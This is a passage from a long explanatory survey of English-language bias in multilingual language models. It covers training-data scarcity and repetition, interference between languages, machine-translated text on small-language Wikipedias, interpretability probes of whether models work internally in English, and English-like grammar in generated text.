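This can't exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however often the text repeats. If λ were 0.1, 485 passes over 100 documents would be worth no more than 1,100 different documents. The effect is already visible for languages with tens of millions of speakers. In the web collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as much text as English, and their models gained less and less from further training as the text repeated. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* encountered the same limit when predicting the results of a larger model trained on 200 languages.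 The biggest prediction errors were for languages whose text was repeated many times in training, and allowing for repetition cut the overall error by almost half.

Repetition also can't add what the documents lack. If the 100 documents are mostly Bible chapters, a model that trains on them 485 times will learn biblical style thoroughly but not how people chat or complain, so it must still take those patterns from elsewhere. For this reason, some developers use a method called UniMax, which limits how often a small language's text is repeated.

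### The curse of multilinguality

In 2020, researchers described the curse of multilinguality, the decline in a model's performance once it takes on too many languages. They attributed the decline to limited capacity. Each new language leaves less of a fixed number of parameters for the others, so they saw a larger model as the solution. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 support part of this explanation but point to a bigger role for data quality.

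Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. English always made up 40% of the text, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When those languages kept their natural proportions, adding more of them left the loss in the original ones almost unchanged, because the added languages were so small that they took hardly any training away from the others. English accuracy on a set of benchmarks went from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. When the languages were instead sampled with an α of about 0.3, the loss rose by up to 0.1. They attribute the rise to the extra weight this sampling gives to very small languages, whose text is often of poor quality.

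Foroutan and colleagues also varied the amount of English in models for 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40% of the text, then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, English could reach 60% of the text without hurting performance in the others. So a high share of English does not itself lower accuracy in other languages, provided they have enough text. However, neither measure would show whether a model's Polish had become more like English.

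Longpre and colleagues did find a cost in capacity, though a mild one. Their equation for the loss in a language, when every language gets the same amount of text, is

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results (this α is unrelated to the sampling exponent). The fitted value of φ is 0.11, so four times as many languages raise the part of the loss due to limited capacity by about 16%. The value of ψ is −0.04, so the part due to limited text shrinks by about 5%, because training on one language improves the model's performance on others. To serve four times as many languages without loss of quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in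 total, which is 32% less text per language. The computation needed grows almost in proportion to the number of languages.

The study of mixture-of-experts models also suggests that limited capacity is part of the reason adding languages hurts performance. These models group many of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only some experts for each token, so developers can add parameters with little extra computation. The study compared the loss in 12 languages between models trained on those languages alone and models trained on 200, with the same amount of text for each of the 12. The additional languages raised the loss by 0.080 in an ordinary model, by 0.032 with 16 experts and by 0.014 with 32. Adding parameters therefore removed 83% of the increase.

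When the same researchers expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to bring the average loss of the original 50 back to its old level. At that point 32 of the 50 still had a higher loss than before, which the average alone would not show. It took 2.32 times the computation to leave none of the 50 with a higher loss.

The DatologyAI team's *UberWeb* (2026) takes the strongest position against the capacity account, attributing the curse to faults in the data that developers can correct. The team trained models on English and one other language in equal parts. Selecting better English text alone improved scores in 12 of 13 other languages, by 3.9% on average, and selecting text in both languages with methods made for each raised the gain to 16.9%. DatologyAI sells data selection, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The 13 languages are also all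 large, and even Bengali, which has the fewest documents, has 15 million. The gains show that poor data causes some of the harm, but they provide little evidence about languages with hardly any text to select from.

These results conflict less than the titles and abstracts suggest. The mixture-of-experts study found a clear penalty in models with fewer than 600 million active parameters and an α of 0.3, while Foroutan and colleagues found almost no penalty in larger models with natural proportions. Small models and heavy repetition of small, noisy collections both worsen the curse of multilinguality. For a leading model, many times larger than any of these, limited capacity is probably a minor problem compared with the shortage and poor quality of training text.

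### How pairs of languages affect each other

Competition between languages is easiest to see in pairs. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small models on each of 83 languages alone and on every possible pair, with a million sentences per language. For the effect of language B on language A they calculated

I = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

L_A is the loss in A when the model trained on A alone, and L_AB is the loss in A when it trained on both. If adding Tamil raised the loss in Greek from 2.0 to 2.2, the score would be −0.10.

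All scores were negative except Croatian's effect on Bosnian, which was slightly positive. The effects differed by direction. Welsh did little harm to other languages, but they harmed it a good deal. Languages interfered less with each other when they shared a script, but belonging to the same family made no clear difference. The matrix also predicted results in larger models. A model trained only on Greek identified the purpose of a user's request in 45.8% of cases. Adding a language with low interference reduced this to 42.7% on average, and adding Tamil or Malayalam, which the matrix had marked as harmful, reduced it to 40.2%.

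The uniformly negative scores exaggerate the conflict. Alastruey and colleagues gave the models in the matrix only two layers, partly to amplify the effects. Every model also trained for the same number of steps, so a language in a pair presumably got about half the training it got alone. Longpre and colleagues allowed for this when they compared 38 languages. They gave a pair a score of zero if a two-language model needed exactly twice as many tokens as a one-language model to reach the same loss, and a positive score if it needed fewer. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest.

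Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. Pashto and Urdu had negative scores with every partner. Unlike Alastruey and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found that a shared language family helps, but both groups found that a shared script matters more. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages help each other mainly through shared pieces of words, which require a common script.

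Minority languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Breton, Welsh and Greenlandic, are well placed to benefit from the pieces of words they share with English and other large languages. But these shared pieces may also carry over the larger languages' patterns. Neither study tested for this, because both measured only how well the models predicted text.

Alastruey and colleagues also found that low-resource languages both suffered more from interference and caused more of it, even though each language in the experiment had the same number of sentences. They suggest that the sentences available in low-resource languages are lower in quality and therefore harder to learn from.

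### Grammar before and after post-training

Unequal data affects a model again during post-training, when developers train it to follow instructions using examples that are mostly in large languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured the result in 101 languages. The test contains 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

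The table shows average accuracy before and after post-training for the largest model in each of six open model families. Chen and Jumelet grouped the languages by the number of tokens in Common Crawl. The last column applies their method, dividing the loss by the accuracy above chance, to the averages.

| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before | After | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
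|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 18% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 13% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 7% |

The difference between the groups is far larger than the effect of post-training. Before post-training, models were nearly perfect in English and Spanish and not far above chance in the lowest group. Chen and Jumelet write that post-training harms low-resource languages most. This is true proportionally, but the lowest group lost the fewest percentage points because it had little accuracy to lose.

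Results for individual items support their reading. Among sentences for which the original model had preferred the correct form equally strongly, the odds of the model getting the item wrong after post-training were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest group as in the highest. Models also lost rare grammatical forms more often. After post-training, Google's Gemma 4 failed 37% of the items it had previously solved that involved the dual, a form for exactly two people or things, compared with 12% for the third person. English has no dual, so this would fit with post-training pulling models towards English, but the rarity of the form could explain it equally well.

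Post-training can do less damage than this. Chen and Jumelet measured losses ranging from 1.4% for TinyAya, a small model built for many languages, to 30.9% for Gemma 4. The developers have not published enough detail about their methods to explain the difference.

Part of the weakness also comes from difficulty recognising which language's patterns to apply. Chen and Jumelet added a short statement before each test sentence, naming the sentence's language in that language. This raised the post-trained models' average accuracy from 78.3% to 80.6%, with low-resource languages gaining most. A statement in English worked almost as well, with average accuracy at 80.1%.

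The test covers only the agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects, and the lowest group includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite. It measures poor fluency rather than majority-language bias, because every wrong answer is ungrammatical. It is still relevant because it shows how weak a model's own evidence is in small languages, and so how much the model could rely on patterns borrowed from other languages.

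### Machine-translated text on the web

Much of the scarce minority-language text is machine-translated. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences that appear on the web in more than one language and found that 57.1% of them exist in three or more. This is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Sentences in the ten languages with the most resources existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

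Text that exists in many languages tends to be simple. English sentences found in only one other language averaged 104 characters, while those found in eight or more languages averaged 60 and were easier to predict. Few publishers would pay people to translate short, simple pages into eight languages, so machine translation is the likely source. People have translated some texts, such as the Bible, into far more than eight languages, so the number of languages doesn't prove that a particular text was machine-translated. But the pattern suggests that machines produced a large part of the translated text in the smallest languages.

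Developers also add machine-translated text on purpose. The DatologyAI team had English documents translated for its models and found that randomly chosen documents helped little, while well-chosen ones raised scores by 5.1% on average. The tests covered knowledge and reading, so a model could learn an unnatural style from the translations without losing points.

Machine-translated text adds a second source of bias to the toy model. Suppose half of the minority-language examples are machine translations that keep the majority language's 90% rate of stating the pronoun. The pronoun then appears in 55% of the collected examples, although speakers use it only 20% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the estimate is 58%, compared with 26% without the translations, and with unlimited examples it settles at 55%. Collecting more text reduces the bias caused by having few examples, but it can't remove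 the bias caused by translations if they make up the same share of the new text.

### The Wikipedia feedback loop

Wikipedia is often one of the largest collections of text in a small language, so its quality matters more there than in English. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published by MIT Technology Review in September 2025, covers several of these small-language editions. Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over managing the Greenlandic edition a few years earlier, deleted most of its articles because people who did not speak the language had written nearly all of them, often with a machine translator.

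The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers who work on the editions in four African languages estimated that between 40% and 60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are informed guesses by people who know the editions, not counts, but even half the stated share would be a serious problem for a model trained on the articles.

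On 12 September 2025, a member of the Wikimedia Language Committee, which rules on proposals to open or close language editions, announced that the Greenlandic Wikipedia would close. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the edition in two decades. The decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, describes most articles as short or unintelligible. It attributes text that was often nonsense and could misrepresent the language to experimental Greenlandic translators at first, and later to tools such as Google Translate. The remaining content was to move to the Incubator, a site for editions that are not yet ready.

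The "doom spiral" of the magazine's title is a loop in which a model trained on little Greenlandic produces bad Greenlandic, someone posts it on Wikipedia, and developers collect it and train the next model on it. The committee's decision documents the bad output and its presence on Wikipedia. Developers are also well known to train on Wikipedia, although outsiders can rarely tell which pages a given model was trained on.

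The last step, in which these pages make the next model worse, is an inference. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the machine-translated pages and compare its Greenlandic. The nearest evidence comes from Foroutan and colleagues, who found that extra weight on small, noisy languages raises the loss, but they did not separate machine-translated text from other kinds of noise. The step is still plausible, because training rewards a model for predicting whatever text it receives. The loop may also weaken if machine translators improve for other reasons, such as developers obtaining better text elsewhere.

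Better Greenlandic text exists. The government must by law publish everything in both Danish and Greenlandic, and the newspaper Sermitsiaq has printed all its articles in both languages since 1958. The newspaper now has its own AI translator, and in Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024), its staff say it works very well. The newspaper is judging its own product, but the claim suggests that nonsense on Wikipedia comes more from the text that general-purpose tools learned from than from any special difficulty of Greenlandic.

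Machine translation has since caused problems elsewhere on Wikipedia. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reported on an organisation that pays people to translate articles with language models. One draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that does not mention the family. Wikipedia's editors adopted new policies and restricted several of the paid translators. The report does not show that small languages were affected, but the remedy would be hard to copy in many of them because it relied on editors with time to check translations against their sources. The Greenlandic edition had only one active administrator to find and delete machine-written pages.

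## Whether models work internally in English

Training mostly on English may also affect the intermediate steps a model takes to produce its output. In a popular account, a multilingual model translates a question into English, works out the answer in English and translates it back. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a news report that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". As far as the researchers knew, they were the first to test this idea.

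If models did work internally in English, that would explain much of majority-language bias. Japanese and Hungarian both have separate words for elder and younger brothers. A model that translated between them through the English "brother" would lose the distinction, even though neither the prompt nor the answer contained any English.

A model's internal steps consist of numbers, so researchers cannot read their language directly. They estimate it with probes, methods for extracting information from those numbers, and call the result the model's latent language.

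### The logit lens

A language model processes a prompt in a sequence of layers. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 in three sizes, has 32, 40 or 80 of them. For each token the model keeps a hidden state, a list of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers depending on the size, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state h by an output matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

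z = U h

P(t) = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s)

Here z_t is the score of token t, and the second equation converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same two equations to a state from an earlier layer. This is possible because the state has the same length at every layer. For example, a researcher can run the prompt, take the last token's state after layer 50, multiply it by U, convert the scores into probabilities and look at the most likely words. Doing this for every layer shows how the prediction develops.

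Suppose a prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur*, and the vocabulary has only three words. If a middle layer gives scores of 4 for "flower", 2 for 花 (the Chinese word for flower) and 0 for "table", these correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and just under 2%. When Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 this translation task, the middle layers decoded to "flower" and the last layer to 花.

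The logit lens multiplies a middle-layer state by the output matrix, which the model does only after its final layer. The result shows what the model would produce if it stopped early, but the later layers may use the state differently.

### English words inside Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. They also added 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. The model had to translate a word, repeat it, or supply it as the missing word in a sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". English makes up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%.

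The table shows what happened when the largest model translated words into Chinese.

| Layers | What the logit lens decodes | Token energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | Nearly all words about equally likely | About 20% |
| 41–70 | Mostly the English version of the right word | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Mostly the Chinese word | Rises to 30% |

Token energy measures how strongly a state points in the directions that affect word scores, compared with the output matrix's own entries for words. At 20%, most of the state's content doesn't affect the decoded word, so the logit lens can't detect it. For this reason, Wendler and colleagues rejected the simple claim that the model works internally in English. They think the middle layers work with concepts, not English words, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English.

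The English stage was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word, and when it repeated Chinese words, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suspect that languages whose words the tokeniser splits into fragments depend more on the English-leaning middle layers. If so, the tokeniser's better coverage of large languages would add to the bias.

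The latent language need not be English. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 166 words to compare Llama 2 with two models made for Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the output was Japanese, Llama 2's middle layers decoded to English, Swallow's to a mixture of the two languages, and LLM-jp's mostly to Japanese. When LLM-jp's output was in a third language, its middle layers favoured whichever of English and Japanese was closer to that language, with more English for French and more Japanese for Chinese. A model trained mainly on Finnish might therefore show Finnish in its middle layers when it writes Northern Sámi, though Zhong and colleagues did not test such a pair.

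### Whole sentences and steering

Producing single words in a fixed format is an artificial task. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four larger models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each output word, they checked whether the logit lens decoded its English equivalent from the model's layers.

When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the nouns *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* appeared first as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words did not pass through English. Across 720 sentences per model, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, a model built for 23 languages. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya-23. Schut and colleagues list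 Gemma 2 as trained for English alone, so the order broadly fits the idea that words pass through English less often in models with more multilingual training.

They then changed the hidden states to see whether the output changed with them. This method, called steering, adds a vector v to the state at some layer:

h ← h + γ v

The number γ sets the strength. Subtracting the model's state for "hate" from its state for "love", for instance, gives a vector for love. Schut and colleagues made vectors for 72 words in each language and counted an attempt as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the intended word. English vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language and the alternative was a vector from that language.

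Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space shaped by English. They argue that in a neutral space, vectors from every language would work about equally well. The result is stronger evidence than decoded words alone because the vectors change the models' output. But even in a neutral space, English vectors could work better because the models have seen more English and represent English words more precisely, so vectors computed from those words contain less noise.

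### A shared space without English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether middle layers need English to form representations shared across languages. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on only the other four languages.

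A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce part of a model's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might respond to the names of seasons and another to Arabic text. Each feature can contribute to the output of several later layers, so researchers can trace how it influences the final word. For each feature f, Harrasse and colleagues calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

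H(f) = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

Here p_l is language l's share of the text passages in which the feature is active. A feature that is active only in Arabic scores 0, one split equally between English and French scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. This pattern held for every share of English in the training data, even when there was none. A shared space in the middle layers therefore doesn't require a dominant language. English still affected that space when present, as the overlap between other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased.

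A feature with a high entropy score can still follow one language's distinctions, because the score measures only which languages activate the feature. A feature that responded to "rice" in English and to both Swahili words for it would count as fully multilingual, even though it would, like English, group together meanings that Swahili separates.

Harrasse and colleagues also studied why models do worse outside English. When they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the last layers, which turn shared meanings into words of a particular language. Arabic posed an extra difficulty because the tokeniser split its words into small pieces, which the early layers had to reassemble. These findings help explain poor fluency more than they explain fluent text that follows English norms. The models were also very small, with at most 178 million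 parameters.

### Disagreement between probes

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked how much of the English signal comes from the probe. They applied different probes to the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

They first applied the logit lens to 16,146 prompts for translating words between nine non-English languages. At each layer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word in a given language. In Llama 2, the English word often kept a fairly high probability. This signal was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in the Swiss model Apertus, where the target language also became the most probable at an earlier layer. The finding is consistent with the Japanese comparison and with Schut and colleagues' ranking of models.

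A geometric probe takes a different approach and ignores words altogether. For each layer, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 texts per language and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each language's states. The probability that a new state h belongs to language ℓ is then

q(ℓ) = p(h | ℓ) / Σ p(h | k)

where p(h | ℓ) is the density of language ℓ's distribution at h and the sum runs over all candidate languages. A state close to those that Finnish texts usually produce will count as Finnish, even if the output matrix would turn it into an English word.

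Bayazit and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English and found systematic differences. For the word-based probes, they generated short continuations from the intermediate layers and identified the language of each with a program. The logit lens, a word-based probe, indicated English far more often than the geometric probe, which tended to indicate the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, both kinds of probe indicated little English, and when the geometric probe indicated a language other than the question's, it was almost never English.

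Bayazit and colleagues also probed Apertus and the English-centred OLMo 2 during training, from 210 billion tokens to about 4 trillion, and the two kinds of probe seldom indicated the same language at any stage. They also compared models before and after instruction tuning and found little systematic shift towards English. This is some evidence against the suggestion that the models in Chen and Jumelet's test lost their dual forms because post-training pulled them towards English.

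Both results can be correct, because a state may lie among the typical Finnish states and still give "flower" when multiplied by the output matrix. Each probe also has a weakness. The logit lens uses a matrix fitted to last-layer states, so its results for earlier layers may be distorted. The geometric probe is fitted to states from texts in each language, so it may partly detect the texts' script or tokenisation.

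Researchers developed the tuned lens to correct the distortion in the logit lens. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b so that A h + b, where h is the layer's state, predicts the last layer's state as closely as possible. They then apply the output matrix. This can cause the opposite error. Suppose Llama 2 represents "flower" at layer 50 and changes it to 花 later. Because the correction is trained to match the last layer, it turns the state into 花 already at layer 50 and hides the English stage. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. In Bayazit and colleagues' tests, the tuned lens moved probability towards the languages of the task, as expected.

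The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English inside a model, and the tuned lens may hide it. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right because there is no independent record of a model's latent language to check them against. Their comparison also leaves out languages with very little text, and most of the models they tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

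### From internal English to biased output

Even a real English stage would not necessarily make the output follow English. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. When a model works in another language, its intermediate states favour English.
2. This reflects the model's computation and is not a product of the probe.
3. The English-like states drop distinctions that the target language needs.
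4. The output therefore follows English norms.

There is good evidence that intermediate states favour English in models trained mostly on English, and weaker evidence for models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. The evidence is most limited for minority languages, which most of these experiments left out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that hidden states resembled English ones more closely in high-resource languages than in others. If English-like states were the main source of the bias, they would be expected to harm performance in German more than in Swahili, though the scarcity of Swahili training text could outweigh this effect.

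To find out whether the signal reflects computation, researchers have to change the model's hidden states and see how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied hidden states from one run of Llama 2 into another, a technique called activation patching. The first run translated the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. When the copied state came from before layer 12, the second run still produced "lemon" in Chinese. States from layers 12 to 16 changed the output to "lemon" in Italian, and states from later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. The model therefore handles the output language and the concept separately, at least in part.

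They also replaced the state for a word with an average of its states from prompts in several languages other than English. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have made the translations worse, but it improved them. This rules out entirely separate concepts for each language. It doesn't show that the shared concept is neutral, because averaging would also help if all the states contained the same English-shaped concept plus some noise.

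Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to look for an English default. They took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, states from layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The copied state also carried the sentence's content, but only from layer 17. The choice between related languages came at around layer 24, and copying a state rarely changed it. At most 12% of outputs switched between Swedish and Nynorsk, the less common written form of Norwegian. These steps occurred in the same order in two other models.

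Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as an English default. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so they would carry a signal for English whether or not it was the default. Dumas and colleagues produced an early switch to Italian in the same way. Qian and Scherrer's experiment therefore does not show that a model asked for Khmer goes through English first. It does show that language signals affect the output at particular depths, and methods that correct the output language by tuning selected layers rely on this.

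There is less evidence that distinctions are lost. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) defines a lexical gap as a concept that a language has no single word for, even if speakers can express it in several words. English has no single word for the Hungarian *öcs*, but it can say "younger brother", and an English-like state could likewise include the brother's age. The low token energy in Llama 2's middle layers leaves plenty of room for information that the logit lens doesn't show. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and they give the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they left out.

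Errors in translation from English don't help settle the matter. "This rice is tasty" doesn't specify whether the rice is raw, so the model had no distinction to lose. A better test would be to have a model translate *öcs* from Hungarian into Japanese and check whether its middle layers and output still distinguish a younger brother from an elder one. If they did, the English-looking stage would be harmless in this case.

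Zhong and colleagues came closest to such a test by asking questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The middle layers decoded to answers that fit the culture of the latent language, and later layers moved towards the answer that suits the target language. This supports the idea that working internally in English brings in English assumptions, but it also shows that a model can correct them before it answers. The set of questions was small, and a probe that exaggerates the role of English could also exaggerate the cultural bias.

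Other work connects hidden states with cultural preferences. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the hidden states of three models when a prompt named a country and when it named none. Of 75 countries, the United States changed the state least when named. The change was 52% to 73% of the average for non-English-speaking countries. The paper describes this as a correlation. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) altered hidden states directly, using questions with several valid answers, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. Gemma 3 often favours different answers to these questions depending on the language of the prompt. Adding vectors to its hidden states moved its answers to English prompts closer to those it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian in eight of nine comparisons. Asking the model to take the perspective of someone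 from the corresponding country was more reliable overall.

Manev's result shows that changing a model's hidden states can change which culture's answers it prefers. But the prompts were in English, so the result does not show that latent English biases answers to Bulgarian prompts. To show that, researchers would have to weaken the English component while the model writes Bulgarian, then ask native speakers whether the text follows English patterns less. *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capability of LLMs and LVLMs through Representation Engineering* (2025) did the first part, using vectors intended to remove latent English. In a model that also processes images, scores on reasoning problems fell, which the paper attributes to image training that was mostly in English. The test measured whether answers were correct, not whether the wording was natural.

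Models also use English explicitly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that they often translated a task into English before planning. Without the translation tool, the agents acted less consistently across languages, especially the models that relied on it heavily. An instruction to reason in the language of the task had almost no effect in two models. Using English as a common language may therefore help a model behave consistently, even if it also brings in English assumptions.

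A model's output can follow English norms even if the model does not work internally in English. For example, a model trained on Greenlandic text machine-translated from English could reproduce the English style of that text even if every probe of its hidden states detected only Greenlandic. Traces of English style in a model's output therefore do not show whether it works internally in English.

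## Majority-language grammar and phrasing in generated text

A sentence can be grammatical but still sound unnatural to speakers of the language. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 胜利者被宣布出来 ("the winner was announced"), from a Chinese essay by Llama 3.1 about a ping-pong contest. The Chinese is grammatical, but it sounds too formal and uses a passive where Chinese writers rarely would. The same phrase is ordinary in English.

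Linguists use the term interference for features of one language that appear in text written in another. In translations, interference is part of translationese, the statistical traces that mark a text as translated. Translationese also includes traces that appear whatever the source language is, because translators tend to use simpler and less varied words than original authors do and to spell out what the original left implicit.

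Translationese often can't be detected in a single sentence. An optional subject pronoun in one Spanish sentence is not evidence of it, but a page with one in every sentence reads oddly. Researchers therefore compare how often a construction occurs across many texts.

### Pronouns in Spanish and word order in Greek

*Multilingual BERT has an accent* (Papadimitriou, Lopez and Jurafsky, 2022) tested an early multilingual model from Google for English influence. BERT models predict missing words and do not write text, so the test measured which sentences the model favored. It used two grammatical choices that English does not offer. Spanish speakers can include or omit the subject pronoun, and Greek speakers can put the subject before or after the verb.

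The test sentences came from collections of real text with grammatical annotation. In Spanish, 283 had a subject pronoun, as English requires, and 2,656 had none. In Greek, 1,446 put the subject first, as English does, and 425 put the verb first. For each model, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculated

r = (average score of the English-like sentences) / (average score of the others)

The score was the model's rating of one word that represents the construction, such as the main verb in Spanish. They then compared the multilingual model's ratio with that of a model trained only on Spanish or only on Greek. For instance, if the multilingual model gave the two groups average scores of 12 and 10, its ratio would be 1.2. If the Spanish model gave both groups 11, its ratio would be 1.0, and the multilingual model's higher ratio would indicate that it leans towards English.

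The multilingual model's ratio was significantly higher than the single-language model's in both Spanish and Greek. Because both models scored the same sentences, the choice of sentences can't explain the difference. The cause could be the dominance of English in training or the use of Spanish and Greek training text translated from English. The method also needs a good single-language model for comparison, so it can't be used for the languages with the least text.

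### The English accent of larger models

Guo and colleagues studied models that write. They asked six open models to describe the subjects of 3,722 Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French, and compared the results with what Wikipedia's own editors had written in each language. To compare vocabulary they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log [Q(w) / M(w)]

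P(w) is the share of word w in the human text, Q(w) is its share in the model's text, and M(w) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. If people chose one of two words 90% of the time and a model chose it 60% of the time, the divergence would be about 9%, with base-2 logarithms. Two random samples of human text also differ, so the first column of the table gives their divergence as a baseline. The other columns show the divergence for the newest version tested from each of three model families, in per cent.

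| Language | Human baseline | Qwen2 | Mistral-Nemo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 26.8 |
| French | 24.3 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 33.3 |

The models are 2 to 4 points above the baseline in English, about 7 in French and 7 to 11 in Chinese. Qwen2 comes from a Chinese company, yet its Chinese vocabulary was the least natural of the three. Guo and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it on a lot of machine-written text, but could not check this.

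A high divergence shows that a model's text is unusual, but not that it resembles English. To check whether the grammar resembled English, Guo and colleagues counted sequences of word classes that were common in English and in Llama 3.1's Chinese but rare in Chinese by native writers. The counts are per 40,000 sequences of the same length.

| Pattern | English example | Native English | Native Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
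|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, "and", adjective | "blue and white" | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | "he was named" | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | "at the end of" | 300 | 3 | 22 |

Llama used the second pattern, which includes many passives, between five and six times as often as Chinese writers. That is still only 28% of the way from the Chinese rate to the English one, compared with 55% for paired adjectives and 6% for the prepositional pattern. Guo and colleagues picked these patterns because they show English influence, so the counts illustrate that influence but don't measure its overall strength. A map of all the sentence structures also showed English influence, with Llama's Chinese closer to human English than to human Chinese.

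All the models wrote more natural Chinese when prompted in Chinese than when asked in English to write Chinese, while the results for French varied by model.

Guo and colleagues then trained two models to prefer answers written by Chinese people over the same answers translated into English and back. On question answering, Llama 3.1's grammatical divergence fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, but its vocabulary hardly changed. Its score on a Chinese knowledge test did not fall. The improvement in grammar suggests that some of the differences between the model's Chinese and native Chinese resemble those that translation introduces.

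No human judgements support these measures. Guo and colleagues tried to collect some, but the annotators found it hard to tell from single texts how natural the language was. They also left out low-resource languages, because their method needs plenty of native text and reliable grammar-analysis software.

### Classifiers for translated text

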